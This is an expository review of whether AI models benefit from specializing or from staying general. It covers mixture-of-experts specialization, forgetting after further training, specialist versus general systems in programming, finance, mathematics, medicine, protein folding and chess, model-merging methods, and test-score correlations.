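Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they listed the 6.25 per cent of neurons, the smallest units of computation, that contributed most inside the experts of six models. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. The neurons for one subject were spread over many experts, and most experts served several subjects, but routers tended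 to send text to experts that held unusually many neurons for its subject. The models do specialize, but only 28 to 40 per cent of the neurons on a subject's list were unique to that list.

A more direct test is to make the experts specialize by subject and see whether the model improves. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts during training. Documents on similar subjects came to use similar experts, although nobody had labelled the subjects. In a standard model with the same design, the experts instead specialized in types of word, such as prepositions and proper names. Both models had 14 billion parameters, used 1 billion of them for each token, and were trained on 1 trillion tokens.

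Grouping the experts by subject made it possible to remove most of them with little loss of accuracy. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy on exam questions by about 1 point, compared with about 10 in the standard model. That is useful for someone who needs a medical model that fits on a small computer. But with all the experts available, dividing the same parameters by subject did not improve performance. The two models did about equally well, and the one with subject specialists scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests.

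## Specialist AI systems against general ones

Seto and colleagues mostly tested each of their sixteen specialists on its own subject. A developer considering whether to train a general model further on code, mathematics or medicine also needs to know what abilities the model will lose and whether a newer general model will soon outperform it.

### What a general model forgets

Average accuracy hides some of the loss. If a model loses 100 correct answers in further training and gains 100 others, its average stays the same, but a user who needed one of the lost answers is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and further training on 12 public benchmarks covering subjects such as logic, law, science and common sense. They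 define forgetting as the share of answers that change from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that change from wrong to right.

The questions are mostly multiple-choice, so some flips are only luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the k options. A guess fails k − 1 times for every time it succeeds, so a model with accuracy a has probably guessed right on (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. If its accuracy after training is a′, the expected share of flips due to luck is

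(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′),

and they subtract this from both forgetting and backward transfer.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 per cent to 70. The model got 20 per cent wrong at first, so it probably guessed another 6.7 per cent right and knew the remaining 73.3 per cent. The correction multiplies that 6.7 per cent by the 30 per cent the model gets wrong afterwards, and subtracts the result, 2 per cent, from measured forgetting. If the model gained no new correct answers, forgetting drops from 10 per cent to 8. Harmon and colleagues give about 6 per cent for this example, which does not match their formula. If the model instead went from right to wrong on 25 per cent of the questions and from wrong to right on 15 per cent, its accuracy would still fall by 10 points, but corrected forgetting would be 23 per cent.

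The correction is probably too small. The lucky 6.7 per cent are questions the model got right by guessing. If further training taught it nothing about them, it would guess again and get 75 per cent of them wrong, not 30 per cent. Luck would then explain 5 of the 10 points. The published figures are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much knowledge each one lost.

The table gives corrected totals for some of the models. The last column shows forgetting divided by the share of answers the model knew before the further training.

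| Further training | Parameters | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 3 billion | 6.8% | 5.1% | 13% |
| Code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 7 billion | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 14 billion | 8.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 32 billion | 6.4% | 5.1% | 9% |
| Mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math) | 7 billion | 12.9% | 6.3% | 21% |
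| Reasoning about code (Nemotron) | 7 billion | 17.7% | 6.7% | 28% |
| Reasoning about code (Nemotron) | 14 billion | 14.9% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Reasoning, from DeepSeek-R1's answers | 8 billion | 9.3% | 15.4% | 17% |
| Reasoning, from DeepSeek-R1's answers | 32 billion | 6.0% | 10.0% | 8% |
| General assistant (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | 7 billion | 8.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| General assistant (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | 32 billion | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9% |

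Models trained as coders lost about as much old knowledge as those trained as general assistants, so much of the forgetting seems to come from further training of any kind. The assistants gained more, but Harmon and colleagues think this is largely because the assistants respond better to plain questions, not because they have more knowledge.

Models with narrower training lost more of what they had known. The mathematics model had known 74 per cent of the answers on liberal arts, which include history, law and philosophy, and it lost 20 per cent. The models trained to reason about code lost more than any others in the table. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics, lost 28.8 per cent, more than half of what it had known. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader mix of reasoning problems, lost 8.4 per cent and gained 9.7 per cent.

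As the coding model grew from 3 billion parameters to 32 billion, the share of known answers it lost fell from 13 per cent to 9 per cent. Forgetting as a share of all questions did not fall steadily, partly because larger models knew more answers to begin with. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for models given heavy reasoning training after instruction tuning.

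Part of the loss comes from a change in how the models answer. Some code-reasoning models buried their answers in program code or gave a number where the test asked for a letter. The coding models also appeared to forget far more when the researchers did not show them worked examples of the format. A user can sometimes recover a lost answer by asking differently. None of the 12 benchmarks tests programming, so the study does not show whether the coding models' gains outweighed their losses.

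Keeping general text in the training mixture seems to protect a model's general abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter general chat model, on a mixture in which three quarters of the language data were protein tasks. Its accuracy on 350 difficult exam questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent, or 25 fewer correct answers. When they cut the share of general text from 25 to 15 per cent, its accuracy fell another 5 points and it predicted protein structures no better. If general text and protein data had been competing for training time, the extra protein data should have improved those predictions.

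### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI built a specialist system for the International Olympiad in Informatics, an annual programming contest for school students. It trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming problems and added a procedure designed for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

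OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this system with o3, the company's next general model, which did not use the procedure. The ratings come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming competition site. The Olympiad had a maximum score of 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Codeforces rating | Olympiad points, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
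| o1 | 1,673 | not reported |
| o1 with more training on programming | 1,807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with the full contest procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

Specializing added 541 points to o1's rating, 134 from the extra training and 407 from the procedure. Choosing among its own programs was still o1-ioi's main difficulty. When the limit was raised from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, its score rose from 213 to 362, just enough for gold.

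o3 did better with a much simpler procedure. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. For example, it would write a simple but slow program and compare its outputs with those of a fast one.

The comparison does not show that a model can gain breadth without losing specialist performance, because OpenAI gave o3 much more computation in training, and the version that attempted the Olympiad problems also had newer training data. A fairer test would have given o3 the same extra training and procedure as o1-ioi. General models can still benefit from such procedures. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, a general model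 with public parameters, generate many programs, then grouped, ranked and submitted them in turn, earning a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad.

### Finance

The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, largely on its own financial documents. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) reports that the model did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks and worse outside finance. GPT-4 then beat it on financial tasks too.

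Hasan and colleagues argue that accuracy (A) and generality (G) still trade off against each other, but that a more complex system can have more of both. They define a system's simplicity as

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β,

where α and β set the shape of the tradeoff. With α = 2 and β = 1/2, this becomes A² + G² = (1 − S)². A specialist with S = 0.25 could have an accuracy of 0.72 and a generality of 0.21. A more complex general model, with S = 0, could have 0.8 and 0.6, and so beat the specialist on both. But another system with S = 0 could lower its generality to 0.28 and reach an accuracy of 0.96.

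The formula assumes a tradeoff, so it cannot be used to establish one. Under that assumption, GPT-4 could still beat BloombergGPT at finance because it had more parameters, more varied data and more training computation. A financial specialist with GPT-4's resources might have beaten GPT-4 at finance. For Bloomberg, though, the relevant competitor was the general model that existed.

### Mathematics

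Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

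A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Google DeepMind had also given its model good solutions and some advice on approaching Olympiad problems, so its preparation was not purely general. The general models were a year newer than AlphaProof and could learn from mathematics written in ordinary language, while little mathematics exists in Lean. Working in Lean did give AlphaProof certainty, because a proof that Lean accepts needs no human grader.

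General models have since moved on to research mathematics. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Astra also leads in using computers and browsing the web, so at least some of the open problems AI helped solve in 2026 did not need a specialist mathematical system. Its range of abilities is little evidence of how much of its training was mathematical, because a developer can make a general model without dividing its training evenly.

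General models differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record, but its 164 on software engineering was behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Training for mathematics may have weakened Astra's programming, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because, as with two people, the models differ in other ways. They come from different companies with different data and budgets. A better test would compare versions of one model that had the same total training, divided differently between the two subjects.

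### Medicine

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares a more closely matched pair of models on medical language. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model with 8 billion parameters, and UltraMedical is a version of the same model that its developers trained further on medical text, so a difference in size or an older starting point can't explain the results.

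In one test, the models read a passage from a patient's notes and had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they had to decide whether a word in such a passage was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

| Test | Questions | Guessing | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
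| Recognize jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap on definitions is small and may be due to chance, but the gap on jargon is too large to be chance. In 368 cases the medical model misjudged a word that the general model judged correctly, and in all but one of these it called an ordinary word jargon. Its mistakes included "tablet" and "addiction". The general model tended instead to miss words that have a special clinical meaning.

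Keng and Sun traced the errors to a few components of the network that favour the answer "jargon". Both models have these components, but the medical model relies on them more heavily. Reducing their influence raised the medical model's accuracy on jargon from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent, while a similar adjustment slightly lowered the general model's. The medical training seems to have done more to change how strongly the model uses existing knowledge than to add new knowledge.

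Recognizing which words confuse patients is a small part of medicine, and the study did not test diagnosis or treatment. Keng and Sun also could not separate the effect of medical training in general from that of UltraMedical's particular data and method. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use. Even with these limitations, a hospital can't assume that a model trained on medical text will be better at every medical task.

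### Protein structure

AlphaFold has kept its lead far better than BloombergGPT. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than earlier systems in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which researchers predict unreleased protein structures. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* contains more than 260 million predicted structures and describes AlphaFold's accuracy as regularly competitive with experiment.

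Specialists also did well at the 2026 contest. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin that took several first places, including one for single proteins. Its system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that another recent specialist, ESMFold2, has produced an atlas of predicted structures that vastly enlarges the known protein universe.

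Liu and colleagues asked leading chat models to write out, without tools, the coordinates of one atom per amino acid for 180 proteins or parts of proteins in three test sets. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Released 2023–24 | CASP 2024 | Released early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random path | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
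| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold, an older folding specialist | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |
| Calpha | 0.821 | 0.667 | 0.909 |

The chat models did barely better than a random path. Breadth is unlikely to be the main reason, because Calpha also contains a chat model, Qwen3.5-9B. Liu and colleagues gave it the output of a network trained on protein sequences, trained it on protein tasks, and connected it to a pretrained network that produces coordinates. The ordinary chat models mainly lack this training and a suitable way to produce a structure.

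The same study comes closer to measuring whether generality reduces performance by comparing Calpha with a system that sends the sequence features straight to the folding network, without a chat model in between. For chains of 100 to 299 amino acids, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For chains of 300 to 600, Calpha's average score was lower on all three sets, by 0.044, 0.160 and 0.025. The gap may exist because passing the information through a general model loses some of it, or because the researchers trained the direct system's folding network further while keeping Calpha's fixed.

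General models can predict more about protein structure than their attempts at coordinates suggest. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 the sequences of 12 proteins with no close match among older published structures and asked it which amino acids far apart in the chain touch in the folded protein. About 37 per cent of its predicted pairs were right, compared with 8 per cent for an earlier general model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 2 per cent by chance. The researchers could not rule out that some of Fable's runs had extra context or tools, and they did not run AlphaFold for comparison.

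In a benchmark that Mungall and Joachimiak cite, 13 general models ranked variants of a protein. The best general model beat most of the specialists that use only the protein's sequence, but not the leading specialist. General models are therefore closer to specialists on some protein tasks than on others, and the gap in folding reflects how they learned as well as their ability.

### Chess

Chess engines also play far better than language models. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best language model tested, o3, reached a rating of about 758 in games against a weakened engine. A human master is rated at least 2,200. Newer general models may play better, but would need to improve enormously to match an engine.

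A language model's chess skill can come largely from an engine inside it. Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model from Princeton, explains its moves in words and has a rating of 2,697, well above the usual grandmaster level. It contains a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that evaluates the position. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the network alone has a rating of 2,987. Without the network, the language model has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

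Under the standard rating formula, a 290-point gap means the network alone would score about 84 per cent against Queen, counting a draw as half a win. Putting the engine's judgment into words therefore weakened this system's play, though more training might recover some of the lost strength.

Engines also benefit from search, which has little to do with breadth. They can examine huge numbers of positions before each move, while a language model that writes out its analysis can examine only a few. LeCun has remarked that people are bad at chess because they can't search the tree of moves, and language models have much the same limitation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites work in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level, with a search budget closer to that of human players. Much of the gap between engines and language models may therefore come from the method and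 the computation available for each move.

### General models that call specialists

A general model can run a chess engine instead of learning to play chess well. Developers already let language models call other programs, including ones for protein folding. The specialist program's skill then takes up none of the general model's parameters or training tokens, so the user gets both breadth and specialist accuracy.

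The model still has to recognize when to call the specialist. Liu and colleagues measured a similar decision in Calpha, which must either activate its folding network or answer in text. It activated the network on at least 95.5 per cent of folding requests in every test, and on at most 1.4 per cent of questions that needed a text answer. If a specialist averaged a score of 0.90 and a general model working alone averaged 0.20, calling the specialist 95.5 per cent of the time would give an average of about 0.87.

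A specialist program also accepts only certain kinds of input. A general model might learn from a research paper that a protein changes shape when it binds to a drug, but a folding program that takes only a sequence cannot use that information. Calling a specialist therefore works best when the general model can state the whole problem in a form the specialist accepts. It helps less with problems like the earlier one about choosing a drug for a patient with a genetic disorder. Liu and colleagues are building folding into a chat model so that language reasoning can directly influence the predicted structure. They have not yet tested whether it does, or compared Calpha with a chat model that calls a separate folding program.

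A general model also often has no specialist tool to call, because few jobs have the fixed rules and clear measures of success that chess has, or as much suitable data as the 84,658 known protein chains that Liu and colleagues could train on. A model that programs well can write some tools itself, as o3 did when it wrote slow programs to check its fast ones. That works for tasks that a short program can do exactly, such as arithmetic or trying every possibility. But AlphaFold's skill came from long training on protein data and does not fit in a short program.

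## Merging specialist models into one

Model merging combines the parameters of several specialist models of the same size, number by number, into one model no larger than any of them, without training on all their data together. The merged model holds the specialists' skills in its own parameters, unlike a general model that calls a chess engine.

Merging directly tests whether skills compete for parameters. If separately learned skills fit into one set of parameters with little loss in performance, they did not have to compete. A failed merge is weaker evidence, because some other setting of the same parameters might still hold every skill. To check, researchers also have to train a model of the same size on all the tasks together.

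### Averaging and task arithmetic

The simplest method is to average the models' parameters. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, further trained 72 copies of a general image model on the same task, with different training settings. The best copy labelled 80.4 per cent of the test images correctly, and the model made by averaging all 72 labelled 80.0 per cent correctly. Adding copies to the average one at a time, and keeping only those that improved accuracy on a separate set of images, raised the result to 81.0 per cent. Averaging therefore need not damage a network, but these copies had all learned the same task.

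Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined different tasks. They started with specialists that shared a base model, meaning that all of them were further-trained versions of the same general model. They subtracted the base model's parameters from each specialist's, added up the differences, and added the total back to the base:

merged model = base + λ × (difference 1 + difference 2 + …).

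The researchers chose the scaling factor λ by testing values on separate examples. With k specialists, λ = 1/k gives the plain average. Merging two image specialists kept 98.9 per cent of their accuracy on average, and merging all eight, whose tasks ranged from satellite images to traffic signs, kept 91.2 per cent. The differences for unlike tasks were nearly perpendicular, so adding one barely moved the model in the direction for another task.

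Task arithmetic can fail even when one model could solve both tasks. In the two-weight model described earlier, the loss is (w − 1)² on task one and (w + v + 1)² on task two, and w = 1, v = −2 solves both. If training starts from w = v = 0, a specialist in task one ends at w = 1, v = 0, and one in task two ends at w = v = −0.5. Adding the two specialists' weight changes gives w = 0.5, v = −0.5. The loss on task one is then 0.25, but the loss on task two is 1, the same as before training.

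### TIES and DARE

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) traced much of the loss from merging to two causes. First, most of the changes that further training makes are unimportant, and when specialists are averaged, these dilute the important ones. Keeping only the largest 20 per cent of each specialist's changes left performance about the same. Second, specialists sometimes move the same parameter in opposite directions, which happened even with two specialists and became more common with more of them.

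TIES deals with these problems in three steps. First, it resets each specialist's small changes to zero. Then, for each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. The size of the changes decides the sign, not the number of specialists on each side. If three specialists each raised a parameter by 1 and one lowered it by 4, TIES would lower it by 4.

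Suppose a model has only three parameters. The mathematics specialist's parameters differ from the base model's by (2, 1, 0), and the code specialist's differ by (−1, 1, 3). The table leaves out the trimming step, which means little with so few parameters.

| Change from the base model | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Code specialist | −1 | 1 | 3 |
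| Averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Task arithmetic with λ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| TIES | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The specialists' changes to parameter 1 conflict. Averaging gives 0.5, which is 1.5 away from both. TIES keeps the mathematics specialist's change because 2 is larger than 1, and discards the code specialist's change. On parameter 3, averaging halves the code specialist's change, while TIES keeps all of it. The TIES result is further from each specialist than the average is. TIES therefore helps only if a small change usually means that the parameter matters little for that specialist's task.

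Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that developers can delete most of a specialist's changes at random. Their method, DARE, removes a share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Suppose 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to some signal inside the network, for a total of 1. With p = 0.9, about 100 changes survive, each worth 0.01, so the total stays at about 1, give or take 0.1. Removing 30 or 40 per cent of the changes noticeably hurt performance without the multiplication, but with it specialists could lose 90 per cent with little effect, and larger models could lose more.

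If two specialists each keep a random tenth of their changes, those changes will overlap on only about 1 parameter in 100. A developer then merges the remaining changes by task arithmetic or another method. Yu and colleagues merged a general assistant with a mathematics specialist, and the result did slightly better on school mathematics problems than the specialist.

### A scaling law for merging

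These studies merged specialists at only a few model sizes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with both size and the number of specialists. They trained specialists in nine domains: five branches of mathematics, plus physics, chemistry, biology and code. They did this for base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, then combined the specialists in different groups with four methods, making 10,866 merged models. This formula fits the average loss closely:

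loss = L* + B/N^β + A₀/(N^γ × (k + b)).

N is the number of parameters in billions, k is the number of specialists merged, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms are a floor that falls as the model grows but does not depend on k. The last term shrinks roughly as 1/k.

For biology, with plain averaging, the fitted values are about L* = 0.64, B = 0.62, β = 0.37 and A₀ = 0.16, with γ and b close to zero. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the floor is 0.64 + 0.62/32^0.37, or about 0.81. The tail adds 0.16 with one specialist, 0.05 with three and 0.02 with nine. Across all domains, merging five or six specialists gave 85 to 90 per cent of the improvement from merging nine. When the experiment was extended to 16 domains, including Japanese, Korean and medicine, the average loss kept falling up to 16 specialists, but most of the improvement came from the early ones.

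The theory behind the formula treats each specialist's change as a random draw around a mean. The squared distance between the average of k draws and that mean shrinks as 1/k, and the extra loss is roughly proportional to this squared distance. The floor is therefore the loss of a model that has undergone the mean of all the specialists' changes, which moves it part of the way toward every specialty.

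The formula does not show that merging harms performance less in larger models. Its floor falls with size, but larger models have lower loss even without merging. Its tail barely shrinks with size in most domains, and code is the clearest exception.

The formula also does not compare a merged model with each specialist in its own domain. With k = 1, the biology loss is an average over all nine specialists, including those trained on algebra and code. Merging more specialists could lower that average even if every merged model were worse at biology than the biology specialist.

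In merges of 32-billion-parameter models, specialists in related subjects helped each other, and specialists in distant subjects did slight harm. Adding the biology specialist lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076 on average, while adding the algebra specialist raised the loss on physics by 0.026. Similar languages also help each other more in multilingual training.

### Merged models against each specialist

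In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues merged five specialists made from Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The specialists covered mathematics, code, languages, safety and following instructions. The table compares the merged model with the best single specialist on each test.

| Test | Best specialist, 8 billion | All five merged, 8 billion | Best specialist, 3 billion | All five merged, 3 billion |
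|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 33.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 54.3% | 42.1% | 41.5% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.5% | 25.1% | 35.1% | 23.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 81.6% | 42.8% | 89.1% | 35.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.0% | 52.8% | 45.8% | 45.9% |

The merged models lost much of every skill that depended on one specialist's training. They kept general knowledge, which all the specialists had in similar amounts. Averaged over all the tests, the merged 8-billion-parameter model still did better than a typical specialist (46.9 against 41.1 per cent), because each specialist did poorly on most of the other specialists' tasks.

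Merging only the mathematics and code specialists reduced performance much less. At 8 billion parameters, the merged model scored 80.4 per cent in mathematics and 49.4 per cent in programming. At 3 billion, the mathematics score fell from 68.2 to 54.5 per cent. Larger models seem to merge better here, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes, from different generations of Llama.

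Some of the loss comes from diluting each specialist's changes rather than from conflict between them. This experiment's version of task arithmetic averages the differences and multiplies the result by 0.8, so each specialist's changes shrink to 16 per cent of their original size with five specialists and 40 per cent with two. A larger scaling factor would dilute the changes less but would also make conflicting changes interfere more.

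### Merged models against joint training

Yadav and colleagues compared merged models with one model trained on all the tasks' data. The table gives average accuracy for two sizes of the language model T5 and two sizes of the image model ViT.

| Model | Separate specialists | One model trained on everything | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smaller | 82.8% | 83.6% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 73.9% |
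| T5, larger | 88.8% | 88.1% | 59.6% | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| ViT, smaller | 90.5% | 88.9% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| ViT, larger | 94.2% | 93.5% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 86.0% |

The jointly trained model came within 2 points of the specialists every time, and once beat them. TIES fell 8 to 17 points short of the specialists. One set of parameters could therefore hold all the skills, but the merging methods failed to find the right values. A developer who saw only the merged models would greatly overestimate how much the skills compete. The gap between TIES and the specialists was smaller in the larger image model but larger in the larger language model, so these results do not settle whether increasing model size narrows it.

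More recent work mostly agrees that merging falls short of joint training. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), which studied customer support models, found that merged specialists did not match a jointly trained model, and that going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) found that merging specialists across both languages and tasks lowered performance on every task. Compared with the paper's best merged models, scores fell from 0.836 to 0.812 on summarization and from 0.724 to 0.600 on sentiment. Better tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

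Wang and colleagues report a more favourable result, that merging approaches the performance of joint training, but they give only a description and a chart, not the scores. Merging nine specialists at all seven model sizes took between 1.1 and 1.4 GPU-hours. That figure excludes training the specialists, which a developer who starts with finished models doesn't have to repeat.

The newest merging methods close most of the gap with the specialists. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) tested many methods on seven language tasks. The specialists averaged about 82, compared with 70 for task arithmetic, 65 for TIES, 56 for plain averaging and 44 for the untrained base. The paper's own method, which recombines modules from the specialists, averaged 81 in the better of its two versions.

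*Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows that some of the improvement comes from keeping task-specific parameters separate. Its basic method produces one fixed model, which scored 74.3 on eight language tasks. An extended version also selects task-specific parts for each input, and scored 79.6, or 96.7 per cent of the specialists' performance. Because the extended version keeps some parameters separate, as a mixture-of-experts model does, it does not test whether all the skills fit into one shared set.

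### Mixing a specialist with its own base model

A developer can also merge a specialist with the general model it came from, hoping to get back what further training erased. Harmon and colleagues tried this with three models of 7 billion parameters, using the question-by-question measure of forgetting described earlier. They mixed each one with its starting model as

merged = α × starting model + (1 − α) × specialist,

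and also tried a version that moves along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line.

Merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixing the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model turned 6 to 14 per cent of the coding model's answers from right to wrong, depending on the mixture, with few gains. OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, did much worse. The mixture often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer. Only OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model, improved slightly. The result surprised Harmon and colleagues because earlier work had found averaging to be one of the best ways to limit forgetting when developers train a model on human preferences.

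By contrast, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* found that mixing a specialist with its base model consistently improved the specialist's performance on tasks outside its specialty. The paper tested customer-support models with 0.6 billion to 9 billion parameters. On public tests, reducing the specialist's weight in the mix from 70 to 50 per cent lowered scores on its own task by 1.0 point and raised scores on other tasks by 4.2 points. Reducing it further to 30 per cent lowered scores on its own task by another 7.4 points and raised scores on the others by only 2.1.

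Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result. They merged only two models, while earlier studies often merged eight or more, and their specialists' parameters may have moved unusually far from their starting values. Yu and colleagues' measurements make the second reason plausible. Ordinary further training usually changed parameters by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining, which is how Qwen2.5-Coder learned to program, soon changed them by about 0.03, and DARE stopped working at that point. Harmon and colleagues did not measure how far their own models had moved, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

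### Why a shared starting model matters

All of these methods assume that parameters in the same position in two models do the same job. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and unit A responds to tones and unit B to letters. A second network, trained from a different random start, has learned the same thing with the units' roles swapped. Both networks work perfectly, but if their parameters are averaged, each unit responds equally to tones and letters, so the merged network can't tell a tone from a letter.

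Specialists that share a base model inherit its arrangement of units. Wortsman and colleagues argue that merging them works because further training leaves them in the same basin, a region of parameter settings where the loss is low throughout, so a point between two specialists also has a low loss. Very large training steps can push a specialist into a different basin.

Yadav and colleagues cite work in which averaging two networks with no shared training caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Some researchers try to prevent this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. One hypothesis is that, after the right reordering, a developer could average any two networks with the same design and training data without raising the loss. Even if this is right, it does not cover specialists, which are trained on different data.

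A shared base model is necessary but not sufficient for merging specialists. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding the specialists' weight changes to the base works well when their tasks are complementary and the changes lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and less well when the tasks make conflicting demands.

The shared base also limits what merging can prove about generality. Yu and colleagues concluded that further training mainly unlocks abilities the base model already has. A base model trained on broad text has already learned mathematics, code and many languages in one set of parameters. Merging its specialists then tests whether several small adjustments to that model interfere with each other. The experiments with languages and with sixteen specialists address more directly whether two large bodies of knowledge can share the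 same parameters, which is a question about pretraining.

### Teams instead of merged brains

Yu and colleagues compare merging models to a comic-book character absorbing other mutants' powers. People cannot combine their skills this way because their brains have no common starting point from which to calculate what each person learned and add it together, and nobody can read out what a surgeon's training changed. When a job needs several specialties, people form teams, as inventors have increasingly done.

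A team avoids the losses in the tables above because each member keeps all of their own skill, but its members have to spend time communicating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a pharmacologist who works with a geneticist has to explain things that a person trained in both would already know. In the earlier example of 80,000-hour careers, ten specialists produced 30 per cent more skilled work than ten generalists. That advantage would disappear if the specialists spent 23 per cent of their working hours explaining things to each other.

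A merged model avoids the difficulties of working in teams because all its skills draw on the same parameters. People accept those difficulties mainly so they can combine different skills, but most of the tests in these studies check one skill at a time. They measure how much mathematics and how much programming a merged model keeps, but not whether it can use both in one line of reasoning.

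## Test scores across people, athletes and AI models

People who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, even quite different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. Spearman attributed it to a single general ability, which he called g. The pattern is the opposite of what one might expect if getting better at one thing usually made people worse at others.

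### One factor in human test scores

To measure how strongly scores move together, researchers often compute a first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures more of the variation among people than any other weighted sum. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's test scores. With ten tests, that range corresponds to average correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56, and an average correlation of 0.4 gives a share of 46 per cent. The share also depends on the number of tests. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for at least 10 per cent of the variance with ten tests and 20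 per cent with five.

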